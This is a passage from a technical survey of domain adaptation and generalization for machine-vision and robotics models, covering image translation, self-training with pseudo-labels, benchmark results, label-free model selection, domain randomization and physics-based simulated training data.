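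On GTA5 to Cityscapes, translation alone gave an mIoU of 37.0 and translation with feature alignment 39.5, against 67.4 for the same network trained on real labels. Hoffman and colleagues had to leave out the semantic loss here because it needed too much memory. CyCADA closed about 40% of the gap in mIoU between the unadapted network and the one with real labels. By pixel accuracy it closed 62%, since most of the improvement was on common classes. (Hoyer and colleagues list a higher mIoU for CyCADA, 42.7.)

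The label of a translated image is correct only if the translation hasn't changed the objects in it. In a test on digits, Hoffman and colleagues translated photographed house numbers into the style of handwritten ones. Without the semantic loss, some digits became different digits, then changed back correctly when translated to the original style. Cycle consistency can't prevent this, because if one generator turns every 3 into an 8 and the other turns every 8 into a 3, the original image is recovered perfectly even though the translated image has the wrong label. The semantic loss reduced the problem, but it relies on a weak classifier, and some digits still changed when it was used without the cycle loss.

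Translation also altered street scenes, often adding a hood ornament at the bottom edge of the game images, as if the camera car had one. Hoffman and colleagues considered the ornament harmless for segmentation and took it as a sign that the translation was working. In a separate test of translation between seasons, the generator put snow on pavements but not on roads, although actual images from the winter domain had snow on both.

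The same mechanism is more harmful for rare hazards. The adversarial loss is lowest when translated and real images have the same distribution of both content and style. If a child runs into the road in a tenth of the simulated images and in none of the real ones, the discriminator can use the child as evidence that an image is simulated, and the generator can lower its loss by removing the child. The label would still mark those pixels as a person. Cycle consistency discourages this because the second generator has to restore the child, but it doesn't guarantee that the child will be kept, as the digit example shows.

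### Self-training, one image at a time

Self-training uses the model's own predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, a developer trains a model on the source data, uses it to label the target images, and trains a new model on both sets. The more successful methods update the pseudo-labels continuously during training. DAFormer, for example, keeps two copies of its network, a student trained by gradient descent and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels.

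1. The algorithm draws a GTA5 image with its labels. The student predicts class probabilities for each pixel, and the source loss adds up −ln(probability of the correct class).
2. The algorithm cuts a square of 512 by 512 pixels from a Cityscapes image and gives it to the teacher. For each of the 262,144 pixels, the teacher's most probable class becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The algorithm computes *q*, the share of pixels for which the teacher's highest probability exceeds 0.968. Suppose *q* is 0.7.
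4. It then changes the colours of the Cityscapes square, blurs it and pastes in objects from the GTA5 image along with their labels.
5. The student predicts the classes in this altered square. For the Cityscapes pixels, the target loss adds up *q* × −ln(probability of the pseudo-label), so the student has to give the teacher's answer for a harder version of the image.
6. A third loss, with a weight of 0.005, keeps the student's features for objects such as cars and buses close to those of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
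7. A gradient step changes the student to reduce the sum of the three losses.
8. The teacher's parameters become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the student's.

Hoyer and colleagues ran 40,000 of these steps, with two squares per step, in 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. The slow update in step 8 makes the teacher an average of many past students, so its labels fluctuate less than any single student's would.

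### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose the Cityscapes square shows a tram, which belongs to the class "train", and the teacher gives a pixel on its side a probability of 0.97 for bus and 0.02 for train, so the pseudo-label is bus. If the student also gives bus a probability of 0.90, the pixel adds 0.7 × −ln 0.90, or 0.07, to the loss. If the student instead correctly predicts train and gives bus a probability of only 0.05, the pixel adds 0.7 × −ln 0.05, or 2.1, which is almost 30 times as much.

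The gradient step therefore makes the student more likely to predict "bus", and the teacher's predictions shift the same way. On the next tram the teacher is more confident, so more pixels pass the threshold, *q* rises, and the wrong labels carry more weight. The threshold offers limited protection even against doubtful labels, because *q* gives every pixel in the square the same weight, so a pixel that the teacher labels with a probability of 0.4 counts as much as its neighbour at 0.99.

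Rare classes are the worst affected. Hoyer and colleagues found that classes rare in GTA5, such as bicycle, began to improve at different points in different runs, depending on the random order of the images, and sometimes never improved. The later a class began to improve, the worse its final score. Their explanation is that by the time the rare examples arrive, the student is already biased towards common classes and the teacher has reinforced that bias.

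Rare-class sampling makes images with rare classes appear earlier and more often in training. The algorithm selects a class with probability proportional to e^((1−*f*)/*T*), where *f* is the class's share of GTA5 pixels and *T* is 0.01, and then draws a random image that contains that class. A class that covers 0.1% of pixels is selected about 2.5 times as often as one that covers 1%, and 134 times as often as one that covers 5%. The algorithm almost never selects road, but nearly every image contains road anyway.

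Without the ImageNet loss, rare-class sampling raised the system's mIoU from 58.2 to 64.0. Sampling all classes with equal frequency gave 62.0. The largest gains were on riders, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. The follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (2023), applies the same sampling to domain generalization.

The sampling works only for classes that are labelled in the source data and appear often enough in the target data. Hoyer and colleagues note that if a class is extremely rare in the target data, the pseudo-labels may not contain it, and the algorithm then cannot select target images that show it. Likewise, the algorithm cannot select images of an edge case that is missing from the unlabelled recordings.

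Adapted models also keep the source dataset's labelling rules. In GTA5 the label for a bicycle wheel covers only the tyre and spokes, while in Cityscapes it covers the whole wheel. DAFormer sometimes labels real bicycles by the GTA5 rule, and unlabelled photographs contain no information that would correct this.

### Results on the benchmark

The table gives the mIoU and the scores on four difficult classes. The rows marked DRN-26 use the same network, so differences between their scores come from adaptation. DACS and ProDA are earlier self-training methods.

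| Method and network | mIoU | Rider | Train | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (DRN-26) | 21.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial feature alignment (DRN-26) | 31.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Image translation (DRN-26) | 37.0 | 15.1 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 28.7 |
| Translation and feature alignment (DRN-26) | 39.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| Real labels (DRN-26) | 67.4 | 55.2 | 39.6 | 49.9 | 73.6 |
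| DACS (DeepLabV2) | 52.1 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| ProDA (DeepLabV2) | 57.5 | 39.2 | 1.0 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| DAFormer (own transformer network) | 68.3 | 44.7 | 65.1 | 55.9 | 61.8 |

A higher average can hide a lower score on a rare class. Adding feature alignment to translation raised the mIoU by 2.5 points but lowered the score on bicycles from 28.7 to 20.4. DACS reached an mIoU of 52.1 but found no trains. A large gain can also come mostly from a few classes. Trains, trucks and buses account for 5.9 of the 10.8 points by which DAFormer leads ProDA.

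Much of that lead comes from the network rather than the adaptation algorithm. With the same basic self-training, DeepLabV2, the convolutional network that most earlier work used, scored 54.2, while SegFormer, a newer transformer network, scored 58.2. With the full set of training strategies, DeepLabV2 scored 56.0 and SegFormer 67.0. Without any adaptation, they scored 34.3 and 45.6. DAFormer's own network scores 77.6 when trained with real labels, and with adaptation it reached 88% of that score.

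The same researchers raised the scores further. HRDA (2022) combines small high-resolution crops, which show distant objects in detail, with larger low-resolution crops, which supply context. Three later methods built on HRDA scored between 74.3 and 75.6. MIC (masked image consistency, 2023) hides patches of the target image from the student but not from the teacher. The student must still predict the teacher's labels for the whole image, so it has to infer the labels of the hidden patches from their surroundings. MIC scored 75.9.

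A network that relies on surroundings can misclassify an ordinary object in an unusual place. Hoyer and colleagues mention this risk for DAFormer, which also uses context, and give the example of a network that mistakes a cow on a road for a horse. The benchmark would not reveal this weakness, because its score for the class "person" depends mainly on ordinary pedestrians.

### Choosing a model without target labels

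A developer without target labels cannot use target accuracy to choose an adaptation algorithm's settings, such as *λ*, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Musgrave and colleagues examined how researchers dealt with this in 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 had code that selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free tests, but the code for five of them used target labels, and the code for the sixth used a different label-free test.

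They then reran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 image-classification tasks, with 100 random choices of settings for each algorithm and task. Even when they used target labels to select models, the gains were smaller than published ones. On the Office-Home task with the widest gap, papers from 2021 reported accuracies averaging 32.5 points above the unadapted model, compared with 12.7 points in the rerun. The gap over DANN shrank from 20.3 points to 7.9.

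On most tasks, selecting models without labels reduced accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. One label-free test, information maximization, gives high scores to models that are confident about each input and use all classes equally often. On a task that adapts from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, it selected a model with 54.1% accuracy when the best available had 95.2%. Another test, deep embedded validation, applies importance weighting to the errors on source examples. On the six tasks of Office-31, a set of images of office objects in 31 classes, it selected models with 3.2% accuracy, no better than random guessing. After Musgrave and colleagues discarded every model with poor source accuracy, the models it selected had accuracies between 45.0% and 91.7%, compared with 73.9% to 100% for the best models.

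Information maximization would be especially misleading for a rare hazard. If one image in 10,000 shows the hazard, a model that correctly and confidently labels every image scores about 0.001, while one that confidently flags half of all images scores 0.69, the maximum for two classes.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether unlabelled data help with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or a new country. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. They chose settings using labelled data from domains that were neither source nor target, which is realistic when a developer has labels from several places. The table covers three image datasets, and its baseline uses only labelled source data, with random changes to the images during training.

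| Method | Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | Land use, later years (accuracy, worst region) | Animals, new cameras (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| True labels for the unlabelled images | not tested | 58.7 | 44.0 |

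Only the tumour and land-use datasets showed clear gains, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. Noisy Student finishes training its teacher before generating pseudo-labels, while FixMatch generates new ones in every batch from the start. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this constant updating may do harm. SwAV first trains the network to group similar views of unlabelled images, then fine-tunes it on source labels. On the other five datasets, which covered poverty maps, wheat, molecules and two kinds of text, no method clearly beat the baseline. The tumour results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points for the baseline and DANN, so the exact ranking of the weaker methods on that dataset is unreliable.

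This evidence has limits. Adaptation does work on some shifts, as Sagawa and colleagues confirmed when most of their implementations beat the baseline on a standard test from photographs to sketches. They also deliberately left out the shift from synthetic to real images, where all source images differ from the target in similar ways and where self-training has made its largest gains. For the animal dataset, they had unlabelled images only from cameras other than the target cameras.

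Some methods are less sensitive to tuning than others. Hoyer and colleagues chose *T* by a rule that uses only source labels, and changing *T* by a factor of five in either direction left the mIoU at 66.8. They also used the last model of each run instead of the one that scored best on the target. But they compared networks and training strategies on labelled Cityscapes images, so target labels still influenced the design. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim later proposed further label-free tests in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022).

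A developer could also label a few target images and use them to choose the settings. Musgrave and colleagues object that those images would be more useful in the training set. This objection is weaker for safety-critical systems, since their developers need labelled target images for testing anyway.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

The networks in these experiments were first trained on ImageNet, which has about a million labelled photographs. Newer vision models train on much larger and more varied collections, often without labels, and perform better on new domains even before adaptation. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, measured how much adaptation still improves one of these models, DINOv2. They trained it on different labelled sources, with and without self-training on unlabelled Cityscapes images, and tested it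 on Cityscapes.

| Labelled source data | mIoU without adaptation | mIoU with adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes (all synthetic) | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn (all synthetic) | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC (all real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

DINOv2 trained on GTA5 alone, without adaptation, scored higher than DAFormer did with adaptation in 2021. Adaptation still added 8 points, but adding two more synthetic datasets to the source instead raised the score almost as much. When the source was three varied real datasets, adaptation added nothing. Training with all Cityscapes labels gives a score of about 85, so the lower rows have little room for improvement. Differences of a few tenths are probably noise, because DAFormer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 between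 runs.

More unlabelled target data did not help much either. Adding more Cityscapes images changed the GTA5 result from 79.8 to 79.5, and adding four other real datasets changed it to 80.3. Englert and colleagues note that *UDA-Bench* (2024) also reports limited gains from more unlabelled data.

Adaptation made the result less dependent on the choice of synthetic dataset. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the unadapted model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. Developers who don't know which synthetic dataset best resembles the target therefore have a reason to adapt. The adapted models also improved on WildDash2, a collection of difficult scenes from many places that was not used in training, even though they had been adapted to the fairly uniform streets of Cityscapes. With GTA5 as the source, the mIoU on WildDash2 rose from 65.5 to 69.0.

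A small number of labels improved the model more than unlabelled data did. Englert and colleagues adapted a model from the three synthetic datasets, then continued training it with 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. It scored 85.1, the same as a model trained on the same synthetic data and all the Cityscapes labels. Without the unlabelled images, the 186 labels gave 83.0.

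Researchers continue to improve adaptation algorithms for large pretrained models, but the gains are small. Englert and Dubbelman (2025), in *VFM-UDA++*, report that the usual loss for keeping features close to a pretrained network, such as DAFormer's ImageNet loss, harms large pretrained models unless it is modified. Their modified loss and other changes added 1.4 points when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that relying on confident pseudo-labels restricts learning to part of the target domain. Its method uses two pretrained models, including DINOv3, to counter this and to provide more stable reference features for each class. It scored 1.3 points higher than strong existing methods.

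Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not key to autonomous driving, and recommend it as a fallback when the domains differ greatly and target labels are unavailable. They base this on averages over 19 classes, none of which is a rare hazard.

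## Training on diverse source data

A developer without recordings from the target domain cannot adapt a model to it, but can train the model on several sources that differ from one another. Researchers have done this in three ways, each with its own assumption about the target.

| Approach | What the developer has | Assumption about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-source adaptation | A good model for each source and, in some versions, the proportions in which the target mixes the sources | The target is a mixture of the sources, or close to one |
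| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several sources | Some relationship between inputs and labels is the same in every source and in the target |
| Domain randomization | A simulator with adjustable settings | The target falls within the range of the simulated variation |

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) state the mixture assumption explicitly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains why domain generalization also needs an assumption. With no target data, a developer can only look for regularities that the sources share and hope they also hold in the target.

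### Mixtures of sources

A mixture draws each input from one of the sources, with fixed probabilities. If a fleet records 70% of its images in one city and 30% in another, its inputs are a mixture of the two cities' inputs. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) studied how to combine separate models, one for each source, into a single model that works on any mixture. They assumed that each model has an average error of at most *ε* on its own source.

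Averaging the outputs of models trained on different sources can fail even if each model is perfect on its own source. Suppose the first source contains only the input *a*, with label 1, and the second contains only the input *b*, with label 0. A model that always outputs 1 is perfect on the first source, and one that always outputs 0 is perfect on the second. Any fixed weighted average of the two gives the same output *z* for both inputs, so it is off by 1 − *z* on *a* and by *z* on *b*. If the target contains both inputs equally often, the average error is ½ whatever *z* is.

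Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input:

*h*(*x*) = Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ*D*ᵢ(*x*) / Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*D*ⱼ(*x*)] · *h*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *D*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in source *i*, *h*ᵢ is the model for that source, and *z*ᵢ is a weight for the source as a whole. In the example, the first model gets all the weight on *a* and the second gets all the weight on *b*, so the error is zero.

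If the developer knows the target's mixture proportions and uses them as the weights *z*ᵢ, the denominator is the probability of *x* in the target. It cancels when the developer averages the error over the target, and the target error is at most the weighted average of the models' errors on their own sources, which is at most *ε*. If the proportions are unknown, equal weights can give an error close to *kε* for *k* sources. The main theorem shows that better weights exist. For any given labelling rule, some choice of weights keeps the error below *ε* + *δ* on every mixture of the sources, for any *δ* above zero. The proof has four steps:

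1. A fixed-point theorem shows that some weights give the combined model nearly the same error on every source.
2. On the mixture whose proportions equal those weights, the cancellation above limits the error to about *ε*.
3. That error is an average of the nearly equal errors on the sources, so each of them is also at most about *ε*.
4. The error on any other mixture is an average of the same errors, so it has the same limit.

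The proof does not show how to find the weights. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, gave the first algorithm for finding them and extended the theory to sources with different labelling rules. Their algorithm may stop at weights that are not the best, but the developer can check whether this has happened.

Because *ε* is an average over each source, the combined model can still miss every instance of a hazard that is rare in every source. A developer with enough labelled examples of the hazard can avoid this by making it a separate source with its own model. The guarantee then holds however common the hazard is in the target.

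*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), a follow-up by the same three researchers, analyses targets outside the mixtures. The simplest form of its bound is *R*(*ε* + *δ*), where *R* is the largest ratio between an input's probability in the target and its probability in the closest mixture. If no input is more than twice as probable in the target as in that mixture, the error at most doubles. This is close to the best possible general bound, because the inputs that become more common may be the ones the model gets wrong. If the target contains an input that no source contains, *R* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

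### New combinations of familiar conditions

Suppose the sources cover dry days, rainy days and dry nights, and the target is rainy nights. The sources include both rain and darkness, but no mixture of the sources contains a rainy night, so *R* is infinite.

The combined model has no useful weights for a rainy night either, because all the probabilities *D*ᵢ(*x*) are zero. The version in the theorem adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so here it takes a plain average of the models, which is the method that failed on *a* and *b*.

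A model may still work on rainy nights, but the sources cannot show whether it does. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians on dry days, 3% on rainy days and 5% on dry nights. Its miss rate, in percent, is

*a* + *b* × (rain) + *c* × (night) + *d* × (rain and night),

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three sources give *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. If the effects of rain and darkness simply add up, *d* is 0 and the miss rate on rainy nights is 6%. But headlights reflecting off wet asphalt could make it 30%. The sources contain no information about *d*, because it is multiplied by zero in all three.

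Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, as the National Academies point out, so safety depends on the assumption that a model responds sensibly to inputs that lie between its training examples. That assumption does not cover a model trained on clear days, rainy days and clear nights and then used on rainy nights. On a graph of rain against darkness, the three sources are corners of a square, and the target is the fourth corner, outside the triangle they form.

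The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with five levels each, such as lighting, weather, road type, road surface, traffic density and pedestrian behaviour, give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A hundred recordings of each combination would total about 1.6 million, and a seventh factor with five levels would multiply that by five. If each source changes only one factor from a standard scene, the sources cover 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 combinations, or 0.16% of the 15,625.

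A developer can choose the 25 scenes better by using an orthogonal array, a statistical design for experiments, to include every pair of levels of every two factors. These scenes would include rainy nights, but only a fifth of the possible combinations of three levels. Covering all combinations of three, such as low sun, a wet road and a white lorry, takes at least 125 scenes, and the developer has to know which factors matter and how many of them interact.

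### Domain randomization

A simulator can produce new combinations cheaply by drawing each setting at random. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, tested whether a network trained on enough simulated variation would treat real images as just another variation. Their network had to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They produced each training example as follows:

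1. The program places the object and up to ten other objects, called distractors, at random positions on a simulated table.
2. It gives the objects, table, floor, background and robot random textures: a single colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.
3. It places the camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around its approximate real position, turns it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in each direction and changes its field of view by up to 5%.
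4. It draws the number and positions of the lights at random, renders the image and adds random noise.
5. It labels the image with the object's coordinates, which the simulator knows exactly.

The simulated training images look nothing like photographs. The trained networks still located eight geometric objects in 480 real images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

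Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomization. The table gives the average error on real images, in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| No camera randomization | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of training quadrupled the error on cluttered scenes, and varying the textures, lights and camera positions did not make up for their absence. The amount of variation within a factor also mattered, as accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures.

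Tobin and colleagues chose the ranges by hand. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, developed an algorithm that sets them automatically. It trains a network to control a robot hand, starting from a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot, and widens the range of each setting as the network improves:

1. The algorithm picks one setting, such as friction, and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws the other settings at random from theirs.
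2. It runs the network in this environment and records how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, it compares the average result with two thresholds. Above the higher one it widens the range, and below the lower one it narrows it.
4. Between these tests, it trains the network on environments drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Ordinary software worked out the solution, so the network only had to carry out the moves. Akkaya and colleagues tested each version ten times on the real hand, with a sequence of 43 moves as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. All versions used cameras to find the cube's position, and most used a cube with built-in sensors to measure the angles of its faces.

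| Randomization | Training time | Average successful moves | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 2 weeks | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic | 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, second-widest ranges | months | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, widest ranges | months | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same network, cameras only | months | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

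Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and gave the network about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During those months, the developers also improved the simulator and changed the network, so the later gains cannot be attributed to wider randomization alone.

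A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, allows a fairer comparison. Two networks had the same training time and settings, except that one used hand-set randomization ranges and the other used automatic ones. In simulation, they averaged 42.5 and 40.5 successes in a row, respectively, out of a maximum of 50. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3, so choosing between them by simulated score would have selected the worse network.

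Randomization mattered even more for the vision system. It raised the average error in the cube's estimated orientation from 4° to 6.5° in simulation but reduced it from 129° to 7.8° on real images.

The hand also coped with some changes that the simulator had never produced. It could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a plush giraffe, although Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how well. They attribute this to the network's memory, which lets it adjust to its environment. In simulation, its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it again. Wide randomization can therefore teach a network to estimate physical conditions as it works, which is more useful than memorizing a response to each one. However, the network's performance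 did not fully recover when the researchers disabled a joint in simulation.

Companies are now combining randomization with simulations built from real scenes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task and then varies its appearance, object arrangement, clutter, physics, robot state and camera viewpoint. With five levels each, these six factors would again have 15,625 combinations. The company reports that robots trained without any real data worked reliably for hours, but these are its own early results.

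### Whether diversity brings robustness

The simplest way to use several labelled sources is to pool them and minimize the average error. Many domain generalization algorithms add to this, usually with a penalty that makes the network's features more alike across sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed tests to find out whether these additions help. They compared pooled training with eight other algorithms on seven image datasets, each time training on all but one of a dataset's domains and testing on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

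On four datasets, pooled training scored 0.8 to 2.0 points above the best published results. Part of that lead probably comes from a larger network and from random changes to the training images. When the other algorithms had the same advantages, they did no better than pooled training overall. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies on five of the datasets. Pooled training scored 63.3%, blending images from different domains scored 63.4%, and a method that simulates domain changes during training scored 63.6%. The leads of 0.1 and 0.3 points over pooled training are within the noise. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every domain, scored 61.6%, and giving more weight to domains with larger errors scored 60.9%.

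One explanation, given in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the added penalties can increase the error on the source data, which also harms performance on the target. The paper proposes applying a penalty only to the extent that it does not raise the source error.

Pooled training is a strong baseline, but its results are far from what a safety-critical system needs. On Terra Incognita, which tests recognition of wild animals at new camera locations, its accuracy was 46.1%. The datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to estimate how poorly a model performs in its worst domains.

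Experiments that change the training data instead of the algorithm give better evidence that diversity helps. Fang and colleagues (2022) studied why CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, loses less accuracy than earlier models on unfamiliar kinds of image. They compared several possible causes, including the number of training images, the captions and the training method, and traced most of the robustness to the diversity of the images. Such a broad collection may already include many of the supposedly new styles in the tests, so some of the gain could come from familiarity.

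The 2025 experiments by Englert and colleagues fit this finding, since the unadapted DINOv2 did better on Cityscapes after training on three real driving datasets than after training on one. But adding datasets also adds images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

### Variation missing from every source

Sources that differ in many ways can still share a misleading pattern. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. More photographs of bears in snow, however varied in other respects, would not have corrected this.

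In two of the three domains of DomainBed's coloured-digits dataset, colour is a good guide to the correct label, and in the third the relationship is reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that pooled training on the first two gave 21.1% accuracy on the third, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Thirteen other algorithms scored between 20.3% and 27.6%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so an algorithm can sometimes overcome this reversal, but only if its assumptions suit the way the domains differ.

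In discussing systems that detect unfamiliar objects, the National Academies caution that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones "along a direction" that did not vary in training, the network may represent it the same way as a known object and fail to detect that it is new. Developers therefore train on data that are as diverse as possible, but they cannot guarantee that the data vary in every direction that matters.

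A linear model shows why more data of the same kind do not help. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. If every pedestrian and other object in the training data is upright, the tilt feature has the same value in every example, so changing the constant can offset any change in that feature's weight without altering the training predictions. More upright examples therefore cannot determine the weight, which affects the prediction for a person lying in the road.

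In a 2025 report, the National Academies describe a controller for physical racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily beat it, because its training had not prepared it for the new layout. The National Academies note similar results in car-racing games. Training on randomized tracks might have prevented the drone's loss if the simulator could generate layouts like the new one.

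## Data from physics simulators and scientific models

Engineers can sometimes use a scientific model to simulate rare or dangerous conditions that are missing from their recordings, then train a machine learning system on the output. This is possible because the laws of motion and electromagnetism also hold in situations that nobody has recorded.

### From equations to labelled examples

Ground-penetrating radar is a simple case. A handheld device sends a radio pulse into the soil and records the echo. Water raises the soil's permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and a higher permittivity slows the pulse. The echo therefore carries information about moisture, which helps in assessing wildfire risk. Wang, Aziz and Alipour (2025), in *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing*, trained neural networks to estimate permittivity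 from the echo. For a test on bare soil, they generated the training data in four steps:

1. They chose the conditions: 116 values of permittivity from 3.5 to 15, 29 values of electrical conductivity and three soil depths. This gives 116 × 29 × 3 = 10,092 combinations.
2. For each combination, a program solved Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, on a grid in short time steps, tracing the pulse into the soil and back.
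3. The simulation also included a model of the sensor, with the shape and frequency of its pulse and the distance between its antennas.
4. They stored each simulated echo as an input, with the permittivity, conductivity and depth from step 1 as its labels.

The simulated scans have exact labels because the engineers chose the labels before computing the echo. To label a real scan, someone has to bury sensors or take soil samples and dry them in an oven.

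Users need to estimate soil properties from a recorded echo, but the simulator computes the echo for a given soil. One way to get an estimate is to adjust the simulated soil until its echo matches the recorded one, which took 14.7 minutes per estimate in this study. A network trained on simulated echoes gives an estimate in less than a millisecond.

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) points out that solving an equation twice with the same inputs gives the same answer. All the variety in the data therefore comes from step 1 and any random noise the engineers add. The radar grid contains every combination equally often, including very wet soil that conducts no electricity. In the field, permittivity and conductivity rose together, from 3.9 and zero on the driest day to 14.3 and 0.117 siemens per metre on the wettest. Maxwell's equations can be used to calculate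 an echo for any of these soils, but not how often each soil occurs.

### Golf on the Moon

DNV's *AI + Safety* (2018), a position paper from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses golf to separate what physics supplies from what only data can supply. After the club strikes the ball, the ball's motion follows a short equation:

acceleration = gravity + (drag + lift) / mass

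Drag and lift depend on the ball's speed and spin and on the density of the air.

DNV simulated about 8,500 shots, roughly as many as 156 players would hit over 18 holes if each took three strokes per hole before putting. A model trained on such shots can help a golfer choose a club on Earth. The only data from the Moon are from a shot the astronaut Alan Shepard hit in 1971.

The equation still applies there. Its inputs differ in how well anyone can know them before the stroke:

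- The mass of the ball and the strength of gravity are known almost exactly.
- The error in the player's aim is random, so an engineer has to estimate its distribution from recorded shots.
- The launch angle and spin depend partly on the club and partly on chance.

To simulate golf on the Moon, the engineer changes gravity and air density and keeps the random variation observed on Earth.

On Earth, a club that launches the ball low with little backspin sends it farthest, and the pitching wedge, which launches it high with a lot of backspin, gives the shortest shot. The order is reversed on the Moon, where the wedge gives the longest shot. Without air, spin has no effect on the ball's flight, and a ball launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* over flat ground travels *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, which is greatest at 45°. With lunar gravity of 1.62 m/s², a ball leaving at 50 m/s travels about 530 metres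 at a launch angle of 10° and 1,180 metres at 25°. A model fitted only to shots on Earth would recommend the wrong club for the Moon, however many shots it was fitted to.

The extrapolation covers only the flight of the ball. DNV assumed similar swing speeds in both places, but a golfer in a pressure suit would swing differently, and the flight equation cannot predict how. DNV acknowledges more generally that a physics-based model gives no information about the variation in its inputs. Similarly, tyre physics can determine whether a car will stop on ice from a given speed, but an engineer needs data on drivers to know how often they brake too late. If drivers behave differently on ice, data from dry roads will not be enough.

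A model's physics can also be too simple. In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes-Benz A-Class overturned when it swerved suddenly at fairly low speed. The company recalled the car and redesigned its suspension. DNV argues that engineers could have checked for this before building the car. In a turn of radius *r*, a rigid car starts to slide at a speed of √(*μgr*) and starts to tip at √(*grb*/*h*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *b* is half the distance between the left and right wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. It tips before it slides only if *b*/*h* is less than *μ*.

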